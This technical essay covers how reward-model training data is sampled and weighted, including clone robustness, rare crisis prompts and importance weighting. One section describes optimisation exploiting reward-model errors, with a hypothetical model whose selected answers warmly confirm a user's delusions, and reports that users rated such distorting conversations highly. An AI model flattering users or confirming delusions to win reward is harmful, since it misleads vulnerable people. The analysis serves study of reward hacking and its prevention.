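Since an answer's Borda count depends on the answers it is compared with, adding copies of one answer can change the order of the others. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang study this problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They call two answers approximate clones if their embeddings are very close and every annotator values them almost equally. Replacing an adjective with a synonym would usually produce an approximate clone. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding one barely changes the other rewards and the clone gets nearly the same reward as the original. More exactly, for any tolerance δ there is a distance ε such that adding a clone within ε of an existing answer changes no reward by more than δ.

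Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test. In the proof, 40% of annotators rank three answers a, b, c, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a. The table gives the chance that the row's answer beats the column's, with 0.50 for an answer against itself. The totals are Borda counts before dividing by the number of answers.

| | a | b | c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
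| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

At first, a ranks first. It usually loses to c, while b usually beats c, so adding a second copy of c helps b more and moves b into first place, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Removing exact copies before training would fix this example, but it wouldn't remove paraphrases.

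Procaccia and colleagues' solution is to give each answer y a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of the embedding space that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the dataset. Training then maximises

Σ w(y) w(y′) P(y preferred to y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

The last term keeps the rewards from growing without limit. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the standard method. In an example of the weights, three points at corners of a square start with 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 of its area. Adding a fourth point close to the third cuts the third's share to 0.025 and gives the fourth 0.395, while the first two together lose only about 0.045. In the voting example, if a, b and c each start with a third of the space, copying c splits its third into two sixths. The weighted win rates stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, so a still ranks first.

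The researchers prove that this method is robust, provided that annotators' rewards change smoothly across the embedding space, and that it approximates training on every possible answer in the space, each counted once. The method therefore treats answers much as cluster-uniform sampling treats prompts, aiming to cover the embedding space rather than match frequency. It also has a similar weakness. As Halpern and colleagues note, the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance measure and boundaries of the space, so the developer still has to decide when two answers count as close.

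To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model simulated three types of annotator.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

The experiment used two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the first, the topic of each description was drawn at random from romance, art and food. The second added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which in effect raised food's share from a third to a half. The reward models were small neural networks trained on embeddings of the descriptions, and the results were averaged over 20 runs. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With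 the weighted method, the average rewards for all three topics stayed roughly the same.

A short calculation predicts the change. If the simulated annotators always followed their stated interests, romance would win 53% of its comparisons in the original dataset and art 50%. If food's share were one half, romance would win 50% and art 55%. The experiment therefore shows that sampling shares can change which answers a reward model favours, even when the annotators are the same.

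It doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers point out that answers to a plain request to describe Paris probably wouldn't divide so sharply by topic, and that the effect depends on the annotators' preferences. Their theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in real datasets each answer often appears only once. They suggest clustering similar answers and treating each cluster as a single alternative, which would make the result depend on the clustering. The weights are also hard to estimate in an embedding with up to 1,500 dimensions. They used 100,000 random points, or about 50 for each of the 2,000 descriptions in a dataset.

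The alternatives in this work are mainly answers to one prompt. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar results when each alternative is a prompt-answer pair, but duplicating a prompt has a different effect from duplicating an answer. Annotators don't compare answers to different prompts, so a copied prompt adds no new comparisons for existing answers. If the model could set the rewards for each prompt independently, the copy would leave all other rewards unchanged. In a real reward model, prompts share parameters, so the copy affects other prompts by giving its kind of prompt a larger share of the loss. In the length example, if the clustering splits chat into two clusters, uniform sampling gives chat two-thirds of the comparisons instead of half. The fitted coefficient rises from 0 to 0.31, and the model again scores the longer summary higher.

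## Rare and high-stakes prompts

Under traffic-proportional sampling, a rare cluster can easily end up with no comparisons at all. If a cluster receives a share γ of traffic, the chance that n randomly drawn prompts include none from it is

(1 − γ)^n ≈ e^(−γn)

If a cluster gets 0.01% of traffic, a proportional sample of 10,000 prompts will contain one prompt from it on average (γn = 1), and has a 37% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of drawing at least one requires about 30,000 prompts, and a 95% chance of drawing at least ten requires about 157,000.

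Missing one such cluster hardly changes average accuracy, but there may be many of them. Suppose 1,000 clusters each receive 0.01% of traffic, or 10% in total. A sample of 10,000 prompts will miss about 368 of these clusters, leaving 3.7% of traffic with no comparisons.

### Estimating what a sample missed

A developer who has clustered the full log can count the missing clusters directly. One who can see only a sample can use the Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953:

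share of traffic in clusters the sample missed ≈ f_1 / n

Here f_1 is the number of clusters that appear exactly once. A cluster that appeared once could easily have been missed, so a large f_1 suggests that the sample missed many others. In the example, f_1 is about 368, and 368/10,000 gives the correct answer of 3.7%.

A longer formula predicts how many new clusters would turn up in m more draws. With t = m/n, and f_s for the number of clusters that appear exactly s times,

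new clusters ≈ t f_1 − t² f_2 + t³ f_3 − …

If the developer doubles the sample, t is 1 and the formula gives 368 − 184 + 61 − 15 + 3, or 233 new clusters, which is again correct. The formula becomes unstable for much larger samples. At t = 3, if f_4 is higher or lower by one through chance, the estimate changes by 81. Smoothed versions shrink the later terms to limit this.

*UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed version to choose the ten worked examples in a prompt that show a language model how to do a task. It adds a bonus for the estimated total number of clusters, seen and unseen, to an existing selection method. On one dataset of conversational requests, this raised accuracy by up to 6.2% for a method that uses the same examples for every query. Methods that already chose examples to suit the query gained less. The largest gain, 12.5 percentage points, was a difference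 of five questions on a 40-question reasoning test. These results suggest that covering more clusters can help, but a prompt with ten examples is very different from a preference dataset with thousands of comparisons.

The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how the developer handles outliers. UCS makes each outlier its own cluster. In IssueBench, 39% of the prompts were outliers. If a developer treated them the same way, the estimated share of traffic in clusters that the sample missed would be at least 39%, though much of that could be noise.

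### How rare serious cases are

Two AI companies have published rates for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT messages. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The table converts these rates into expected counts in a random sample of 10,000.

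| Kind of case | Unit | Rate | Expected in 10,000 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | ChatGPT messages | 0.01% | 1 | 37% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT messages | 0.03% | 3 | 5% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | ChatGPT messages | 0.05% | 5 | 0.7% |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Claude.ai conversations | 0.076% | 8 | 0.05% |
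| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | Claude.ai conversations | about 0.33% | 33 | practically 0 |

The two companies use different units and definitions, so the gap between their figures doesn't mean that Claude's users are more often in crisis. By either measure, a traffic-proportional sample contains very few crisis prompts to learn from. Five prompts about suicide can't cover questions from a teenager, a worried friend, a nurse and a novelist, let alone the different ways each might ask.

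Cluster-uniform sampling would help only if these prompts had their own cluster. With 400 clusters, that cluster would get 25 of the 10,000 comparisons. But people mention suicidal thoughts while asking about debt, divorce or exams, and clustering by topic would scatter those prompts. OpenAI wrote in a later post that signs of risk can be spread over many messages, in which case no single prompt would reveal them.

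Topic still helps a developer find rare, high-stakes prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Another way to find rare prompts is to run a classifier over the whole log, but false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of messages that show psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. If 100 messages in a million are real cases, it finds 90 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so reviewers read about 12 flagged messages for each real one. OpenAI acknowledges that its own detection involves a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

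### Adding stakes to the allocation

The learning rule from Rolf and colleagues minimises average error, which treats every error as equally costly. If an error in cluster k costs s_k, the developer should instead minimise the sum of γ_k s_k error_k. The derivation stays the same, with γ_k s_k in place of γ_k:

α_k ∝ (γ_k s_k σ_k²)^(1/(p+1))

In the four-cluster example, cluster 4 could hold either requests for limericks or questions about drug doses. Suppose an error about a dose does 100 times as much harm as an error anywhere else, all clusters are equally hard to learn, and p is 0.5.

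| Allocation | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split if cluster 4 is limericks | 5,846 | 2,943 | 867 | 344 |
| Best split if cluster 4 is drug doses | 3,424 | 1,724 | 508 | 4,344 |
| Cluster-uniform | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The uniform rule gives limericks seven times too many comparisons and drug doses a little over half of what they need. In the drug-dose case, it also gives about five times too many to cluster 3, which isn't dangerous. Equal shares would be best only if the harm from an error were inversely proportional to traffic, which means 2.8 times as much harm in cluster 2 as in cluster 1, 17.5 times as much in cluster 3 and 70 times as much in cluster 4.

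With more clusters, the uniform rule can give a high-stakes cluster far too few comparisons. Suppose a cluster of prompts about suicide has 0.05% of traffic and 399 other clusters share the rest equally. Out of 10,000 comparisons, the uniform rule gives the suicide cluster 25, which is the best number if an error there is five times as harmful as one elsewhere. The best number is about 9 if errors are equally harmful everywhere, 181 if an error there is 100 times as harmful, and 788 if it is 1,000 times as harmful.

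Not knowing in advance which small clusters are dangerous is a good reason to investigate them, but it doesn't support equal shares as a way of reducing expected harm. A developer who knows nothing about the stakes has to use the same expected harm for every cluster. That value then cancels out of the formula, leaving the ordinary power allocation.

The formula requires an estimate of s. Clinicians, lawyers and records of past incidents can help, but the estimate will be rough. At p = 0.5, an estimate that is ten times too high gives the cluster 4.6 times as many comparisons, relative to other clusters, as the correct value would. At p = 0.2, which is closer to several of the exponents that Rolf and colleagues fitted, it gives 6.8 times as many. A single number also can't distinguish between a model that gives a lethal dose and one that refuses to give a safe dose.

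### When training exploits the reward model's mistakes

A reward model's mistakes become more frequent when a developer optimises answers against it, because optimisation favours answers that score too high. Suppose a language model is answering a user with delusions, and one in 100 of its answers warmly and fluently confirms the delusion. Suppose the reward model gives these answers its highest score and ranks all the others correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the reward model is about 98% accurate. But if the developer generates 10 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will confirm the delusion about 10% of the time. With 100 answers, the rate rises to about 63%.

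This kind of mistake is hard to find when the cluster has few comparisons. The chance that at least one comparison includes the harmful kind of answer is 10% with five comparisons and 97% with 181.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general result about the gap between a reward model's average error and the harm from optimising against it. They measure the harm as regret, the true reward of a good reference policy minus the true reward of the answers that the developer's method selects. For a given prompt, let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers that the language model normally writes. Let C, the coverage coefficient, measure how unusual the reference policy's answers are for the language model. If the reference policy always gives an answer that the language model writes 1% of the time, C is 100. Then for any selection method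 and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε² for which

regret ≥ ¼ √(C ε²)

With rewards between 0 and 1, a typical error of 0.1 and C = 100, regret can reach at least 0.25. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, because optimisation selects answers that the language model rarely gives, and these contribute little to the average.

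This worst-case result proves that such rewards exist, but not that they are common, and the paper notes that squared error may make its bounds pessimistic. One of the paper's selection methods achieves the best regret possible in this setting, which guarantees that the method is safe if the reward model's error is small enough relative to C.

The bound applies to one prompt at a time, and the average error over traffic can be small even when the error in a rare cluster is large. Suppose the typical error is 0.5 in a cluster with 1% of traffic and 0.05 everywhere else. The root-mean-square error over all traffic is only 0.07, but the potential regret in the rare cluster is ten times as high as elsewhere for the same C.

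Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, on school maths problems. As N increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Accuracy didn't fall with their alternative, which limits how far a high score can raise an answer's chance of selection. More cautious optimisation can therefore partly substitute for extra comparisons.

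*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to the use of squared error. Doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not which answer wins. Best-of-N is optimal if the learned reward and the true reward imply similar win rates between pairs of answers. Comparing win rates is a fairer test of a model that learns from comparisons, but with only five comparisons in a cluster, a developer has almost no evidence that the win rates are close.

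*Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) provides some experimental evidence of the mechanism. It reports that reward models made more wrong selections as the number of sampled answers grew, because they sometimes gave high scores to unfamiliar wrong answers. These were rare answers to prompts that were not rare themselves. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the same happens with rare kinds of preference, for which a reward model gets little training signal and becomes overconfident, and uses this argument to motivate a proposed training method.

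In simulated tasks, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) gave one group's preferences ten times as much data as the others'. This imbalance biased the learned reward. A standard way of combining that reward with the task's own reward then lost at least 0.1 on normalised measures of reward and safety cost, while the paper's method lost less than 0.02. The experiment varied the balance of preferences rather than prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about rare clusters.

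The prompts used in reinforcement learning also affect the danger. If a developer draws 31,000 of them from traffic, as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, only about 16 will show signs of suicidal thoughts at ChatGPT's rate, so training will have little direct effect on answers to such prompts. Adding a thousand more to reinforcement learning, without adding comparisons to the reward model's data, would increase that effect where the reward model is least reliable. The developer should also test the reward model on answers that the current language model writes to these prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead when its prompts and answers differ from those used in training.

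### When more rare prompts don't help

More comparisons from a rare cluster are useful only if the labels are good, and in sensitive conversations even experts often disagree. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, and they agreed 71–77% of the time. If each question has a right answer and the experts err independently, each expert is right 82–87% of the time. At the midpoint of that range, a majority vote of three experts would be right about 94% of the time. Labeling 60 prompts three times each may therefore be better than labeling 180 prompts once, although disagreement over values won't average out.

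Users can give high ratings to conversations that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often with regret. If a developer used such ratings as labels, extra data from the highly rated conversations would strengthen the wrong preference in the reward model. However, the ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

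The same researchers then tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out harmful deference to the AI, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Stronger selection did not change the rate of harmful deference much, though noise in the answer grader could hide a modest effect. The researchers recommend explicitly training preference models on empowerment, which means changing what annotators look for as well as which prompts they see.

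Evidence on reward models in specialised subjects is also mixed. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. The best general language model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, while models fine-tuned as judges or reward models scored between 62.6% and 78.3%. The paper suggests that legal preference data is scarce and that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

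Model size may explain much of that gap, because none of the fine-tuned models has more than 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B, a general model, scored 75.7%, and two reward models of the same size and family scored about 78%, so general preference training seems to have helped a little, even in law. Training on legal comparisons brought "limited and inconsistent gains". Giving the judge a reference answer helped more, raising Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%. For some rare subjects, a developer might do better to pay an expert for a correct answer than for more comparisons.

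Less common languages are another weak spot. *mR3* (2025) notes that reward models still do worse in other languages than in English. Neither sampling rule will correct this if the topic clusters mix languages.

A developer can also search directly for the reward model's failures, whatever cluster they fall in. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a method that generates answers the reward model scores wrongly, then fine-tunes the reward model on them. On average, this made the two reward models tested more robust to altered answers, though the search missed some failures.

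For dangers that developers already know about, collecting dedicated data is clearly better than giving each cluster an equal share, because the whole extra budget goes where errors are seriously harmful. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people in crisis, has 718 tasks with scoring criteria written by clinicians. It would take a random sample of about 1.4 million ChatGPT messages to find that many with signs of suicidal thoughts.

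OpenAI likewise built a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimates that unwanted answers in such conversations in real traffic fell by 65%. It had worked with clinicians on detailed guidelines and changed both the product and the model's training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the prompts. There was no comparison with a uniform sample in these figures.

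Dedicated datasets cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Sampling equally from every cluster is a good way to look for others, as long as the developer uses the sample for that purpose and not as the preference dataset itself. With 400 clusters, reading five prompts from each means reading 2,000 prompts, without collecting any comparisons. The developer can then give a larger share of the dataset to the clusters where a wrong answer could do harm.

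## Reweighting a sample after it is collected

A developer who buys extra comparisons for rare or dangerous clusters can still train the reward model for ordinary traffic. Each cluster's share of the training loss depends on its sampling share α_k and on the weight w_k that the developer gives its comparisons:

share of the loss = α_k w_k / Σ_j α_j w_j

The right weights can therefore make any sample match any target distribution, as long as every cluster in the target has some comparisons. In the four-cluster example, weights of 2.8, 1, 0.16 and 0.04 made the uniform sample match traffic. The developer can either multiply each comparison's loss by its weight or draw comparisons during training in proportion to their weights. The two methods have the same effect on average.

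### Where the weights come from

If the developer recorded each prompt's probability of entering the sample, the simplest choice is the Horvitz–Thompson weight, which is 1 divided by that probability. Suppose the developer draws 2,500 prompts from each cluster. A prompt from cluster 4, which has 10,000 prompts in the log, had a 25% chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 4 and represents four logged prompts. A prompt from cluster 1, which has 700,000, gets a weight of 280. These weights are also useful when the probabilities differ within a cluster, such as when the developer favoured complex prompts or capped the number per user.

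Often nobody controlled each prompt's chance of selection, but post-stratification can still weight each cluster to match a share that the developer knows from another source. Suppose 30% of the prompts in a public chat log concern programming, compared with 4.6% of the developer's own traffic. Programming comparisons then get a weight of 0.15 and all others get 1.36. This corrects the mix of topics, but it assumes that programming questions in the public log resemble those that the developer's users ask. If visitors to the public site mostly post puzzles to test the models, programming will have the correct share of the weighted dataset but will still consist mostly of those puzzles.

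Raking is for a developer who knows the share of each topic and of each language, but not of each combination. It scales the weights to match the topic shares, then the language shares, and repeats until both match. For example, a sample might be 50% code and 20% non-English, with the same language mix in code as elsewhere, while the targets are 20% and 40%. Raking multiplies the weights of coding prompts by 0.4 and those of other topics by 1.6, then English prompts by 0.75 and those in other languages by 2, so a non-English coding prompt gets a weight of 0.8. With 400 topics, three levels of difficulty and two levels of stakes, raking needs 405 known shares instead of 2,400, but it keeps whatever association between topic and difficulty the sample has.

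### What weighting costs

Unequal weights reduce precision, because a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the result. In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

When the weights turn sampling shares α_k into target shares t_k, this becomes n / Σ (t_k² / α_k). The table shows the results for the 10,000 comparisons in the running example.

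| Sampling rule | Effective comparisons, traffic target | Effective comparisons, uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-proportional | 10,000 | 1,230 |
| Traffic share to the power 2/3 | 9,330 | 3,500 |
| Square root of traffic share | 8,490 | 5,370 |
| Cluster-uniform | 4,510 | 10,000 |

If a developer samples uniformly and later reweights the data to match traffic, the effective sample size is 45% of the number of comparisons collected. If the developer samples by traffic and later weights every cluster equally, it is 12%, because the 100 comparisons in cluster 4 must then account for a quarter of the loss, with a weight of 25 each. If cluster 4 had 0.1% of traffic instead of 1%, with the difference going to cluster 1, reweighting the traffic sample to uniform would leave only about 155 effective comparisons, while reweighting the uniform sample to traffic would still leave 4,410.

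This asymmetry depends on how traffic is distributed. With K clusters, weighting a uniform sample to match traffic divides the effective sample size by at most K, which can be large, whereas weighting a traffic sample to a uniform target can divide it by any amount. In the earlier example of 400 clusters that follow Zipf's law, the biggest cluster has 15% of traffic but only 25 comparisons under uniform sampling, each of which needs a weight of 61. The uniform sample then provides about 660 effective comparisons for the traffic target, while the traffic sample provides about 3,040 for the uniform target. A square-root sample provides about 4,450 for the traffic target and 7,760 for the uniform target. For a developer who is unsure of the target, square-root sampling is the safer choice in both examples.

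Kish's formula describes the precision of an overall average, assuming the same spread in every cluster. It doesn't mean that weighting a uniform dataset loses half its information, because the model still uses all 2,500 comparisons in cluster 4 for whatever it can learn about that cluster separately.

Weight trimming reduces the loss of precision by capping the largest weights. If the developer weights the traffic sample to a uniform target but caps the weights at 10, the effective sample size doubles to about 2,490. The cap also cuts cluster 4's share of the training loss from 25% to 12%, so the developer has in effect chosen a different target. A smoother alternative is to raise the weights to a power. Using the square roots of the full weights trains the model on the square-root mix and keeps about 6,700 effective comparisons.

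### When to weight at all

Economists also disagree about weights. *What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2015) distinguishes between describing a population and estimating causal effects. A description needs weights whenever the sample's mix differs from the population's. Suppose a reward model is right on 80%, 75%, 65% and 60% of comparisons in clusters 1 to 4. Its unweighted accuracy on a test set drawn evenly from the clusters is 70%, but its accuracy is 78% when each cluster is weighted by its share of traffic.

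Training is more like estimating effects, where weights can do harm. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) cites a result by Shimodaira that if a model can represent the truth, the unweighted fit is the best possible with enough data. For example, suppose annotators in all four clusters prefer longer answers to the same degree, with a true coefficient of 1. From a uniform sample of 10,000, the unweighted fit has a standard error of 0.023. Weighting the sample to match traffic raises the standard error to 0.034 without any benefit.

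Weights are useful when the model is misspecified, because they then determine the compromise between clusters. In the earlier example of a model that scores answers only by length, annotators preferred longer answers in chat and shorter ones in summaries. A sample with equal numbers of each gave a length coefficient of 0. Weighting chat by 1.8 and summaries by 0.2 would change the coefficient to 0.78, the same value as a sample drawn in proportion to traffic.

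Solon and his co-authors recommend fitting the model both with and without weights, since a large gap between the results is a sign of misspecification. Here the results are 0 and 0.78, so the developer should let the coefficient depend on the kind of request, which is a better remedy than either set of weights. They also warn that a weighted fit needn't equal the population's average effect. In this example the traffic-weighted average of the true coefficients is 0.80, not 0.78.

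For a large reward model, the same check requires training it twice, with and without the weights, and measuring both versions' accuracy on held-out comparisons in each cluster. If they are equally accurate in every cluster, the developer can leave the weights out.

### Selection that depends on the label

Prompt weights can correct the mix of prompts but not a dataset in which the chance of keeping a comparison depends on which answer won. Suppose annotators prefer answer A with probability p, and the developer keeps a fraction s_A of the comparisons that A wins and s_B of those that B wins. The odds in the remaining data are

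p / (1 − p) × s_A / s_B

A weight on the prompt multiplies A's wins and B's wins equally, so it cancels out of these odds.

Thumbs-up feedback is hard to reweight because satisfied and dissatisfied users may leave ratings at different, unknown rates. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an answer, but only 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 6% of dissatisfied ones. Then only 44% of the ratings are positive. Weights of 50 for positive ratings and 16.7 for negative ones would restore the correct 70%, but the developer can't calculate these weights without knowing how often each group leaves ratings. The log doesn't record what users who left no rating thought, so the developer would have to survey a random sample of users to estimate the rates, which might differ from cluster to cluster.

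Dropping contested pairs, as HelpSteer2 did, widens the score gaps that a Bradley–Terry model learns. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently, each prefers A with probability 70%, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. All three choose A 34.3% of the time and B 2.7% of the time, so A wins 93% of the remaining comparisons, and the model learns a score gap of 2.54 instead of 0.85. In general, requiring m annotators to be unanimous multiplies every gap by m. The answers keep their order, but reinforcement learning will push harder towards the favoured one. If the developer filters only some clusters, it will push harder in those.

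This filter also changes the mix of prompts. It keeps 37% of pairs when annotators split 70–30 but 86% when they split 95–5, so clusters with more disagreement shrink. Post-stratification can restore these clusters' shares of the loss, but it can't restore the size of their score gaps.

Alternatively, a developer can keep contested pairs and record the disagreement. *Command A* (2025), which describes Cohere's language model for businesses, reports a reward model trained with a label of 0.5 for tied pairs. The loss on such a pair is lowest when the reward model gives both answers the same score. In the example above, if the developer used the fraction of annotators who chose A as the label, the model would learn the correct gap of 0.85.

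### Equal draws with weights in CluSTER

CluSTER, the method by Kim and colleagues that groups examples by their effect on the model, combines equal draws with weights. It limits each cluster to 1.5 times the average size, then cuts all clusters to the size of the smallest. The developer can cut them further by keeping only a chosen fraction of each. In both steps CluSTER keeps the examples farthest from the cluster's centre, because those near the centre tend to push the model in the same direction. Each processor trains on one cluster, so every batch contains equal numbers from all K of them. Each example's loss gets the weight

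w_c = K × (examples in cluster c before the cuts) / (examples in the whole dataset)

The weight for each cluster is its share of the original dataset times the number of clusters, K. This is an ordinary importance weight, since each cluster makes up 1/K of the sample.

The motivation is that less noisy gradients make training faster and more stable. Suppose a batch has B examples, gradients vary by S²_within inside clusters, and the clusters' average gradients vary by S²_between. If the clusters are of equal size and the batch is a small part of the dataset, the variance of the batch's average gradient is

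- (S²_within + S²_between) / B when the batch is a random draw from the whole dataset
- S²_within / B when it contains equal numbers from every cluster

Equal draws remove the variation that comes from batches containing different shares of each cluster. Kim and colleagues warn that when clusters differ in size, the weighted average is still correct on average but may have a higher total variance than under random sampling. In the running example, equal draws weighted back to traffic have a variance of 2.22 S²_within / B, which is lower than under random sampling only if S²_between is more than 1.22 times S²_within. A developer whose target is traffic could instead draw from the clusters in proportion to traffic in each batch, which removes the between-cluster term without multiplying the within-cluster term by 2.22.

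The weighted gradient is guaranteed to be correct on average only if examples are also chosen at random within each cluster, but CluSTER is designed to pick unusual ones. Kim and colleagues compared the average gradients before and after selection on a code dataset and found that they pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. However, the subsets they tested kept at least 70% of every cluster.

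The experiments tested the method on instruction tuning with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives average benchmark scores for the 7-billion-parameter models tuned on the smallest subsets of two datasets.

| Dataset | Share of data used | Random subset | CluSTER | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder (code) | 40% | 54.7 | 55.9 | 57.6 |
| MedInstruct (medicine) | 31% | 47.3 | 48.0 | 48.5 |

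On the medical data, training took 0.30 hours instead of 0.99, a cut of 69.6%. Nearly all of the saving came from using less data, since training on a random subset of the same size took 0.32 hours. Selecting the examples took another 0.13 hours, which reduced the overall saving to about 57%.

Kim and colleagues also ran CluSTER without its weights on two code datasets.

| Dataset | Share of data used | Without weights | With weights |
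|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder | 79% | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| Magicoder | 59% | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 68% | 48.0 | 52.3 |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 51% | 49.8 | 51.7 |

The weights helped every time, but the Magicoder clusters were so similar in size that the weights ranged only from 0.79 to 1.13. By Kish's formula, such weights give an effective sample size that is 98% of the actual one. It's surprising that such a small adjustment would add more than a point. Some of the gain may be noise, since each setting had three runs and scores on individual benchmarks often varied by one to three points between runs. Drawing evenly from clusters, tested as a separate baseline, brought no clear benefit on its own. It scored 55.8 on the full Magicoder dataset, below the 57.6 for random sampling, and the two scored nearly the same on the medical data. The experiments don't cover reward models, or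 weights as unequal as 2.8 and 0.04.

### Weights in deep networks

Weighting assumes that giving an example more weight changes what the model learns. This may no longer hold when a network fits its training data perfectly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), networks trained with very different class weights behaved similarly.

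The shape of the loss explains why. When the chosen answer already leads by a large margin Δ, the Bradley–Terry loss is close to e^(−Δ), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−Δ) = e^(−(Δ − log w))

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting log w from the lead. In the running example, cluster 1's weight is 70 times cluster 4's, which amounts to a difference of 4.2 in the lead. That is a lot when typical leads are 1 or 2, but it hardly matters once continued training has raised them to 50. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this fading effect formally.

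Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples from one class also had a lasting effect, which weighting the loss in the opposite direction did not cancel. So when a network is trained to a perfect fit, a developer can't count on weights to make a sample drawn evenly across clusters act like one drawn in proportion to traffic. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a consistent pattern in a small replication.

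Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the loss's exponential tail. They replaced it with a loss that shrinks as a power of the margin, so that weights still have an effect when margins are large. With weights, their loss beat the weighted standard loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. In their theoretical analysis, the cube of the usual weight worked, so a class with a tenth as many examples as the other needed a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. If a reward model were trained with this loss, however, a score gap would no longer correspond to the log-odds of an annotator's choice.

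Reward models seldom train for long enough to reach this stage. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that one epoch is standard practice, although they trained eight of their eighteen best models for two. The Command A team found that performance collapsed on a second epoch because the reward model had memorised the data. They trained theirs for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then moved to about 350,000 better ones. By comparison, when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Such training usually lasts three or four epochs.

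Weights have their full effect at the start of training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that if all answers start with equal rewards, then after one gradient step the gap between two answers' rewards is proportional to the difference between their net scores (wins minus losses). An answer with 60 wins and 40 losses has a net score of 20 and ranks above one with two wins and no losses. If the developer gave the second answer's comparisons a weight of 10, the two would tie.

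*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines what happens between these extremes. A small network was trained on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In the paper's simplified model, when common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, common distinctions are learned about √R times as fast. Weights in this model change the speed of learning but not the final result.

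Weights therefore probably work in a reward model trained for one epoch, and such a model may need them more than a fully trained one would. This is an inference from the length of training and from results on other tasks, because none of these studies varied cluster weights in a reward model. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) also cites earlier findings that weights affect larger models less, which is a reason for caution.

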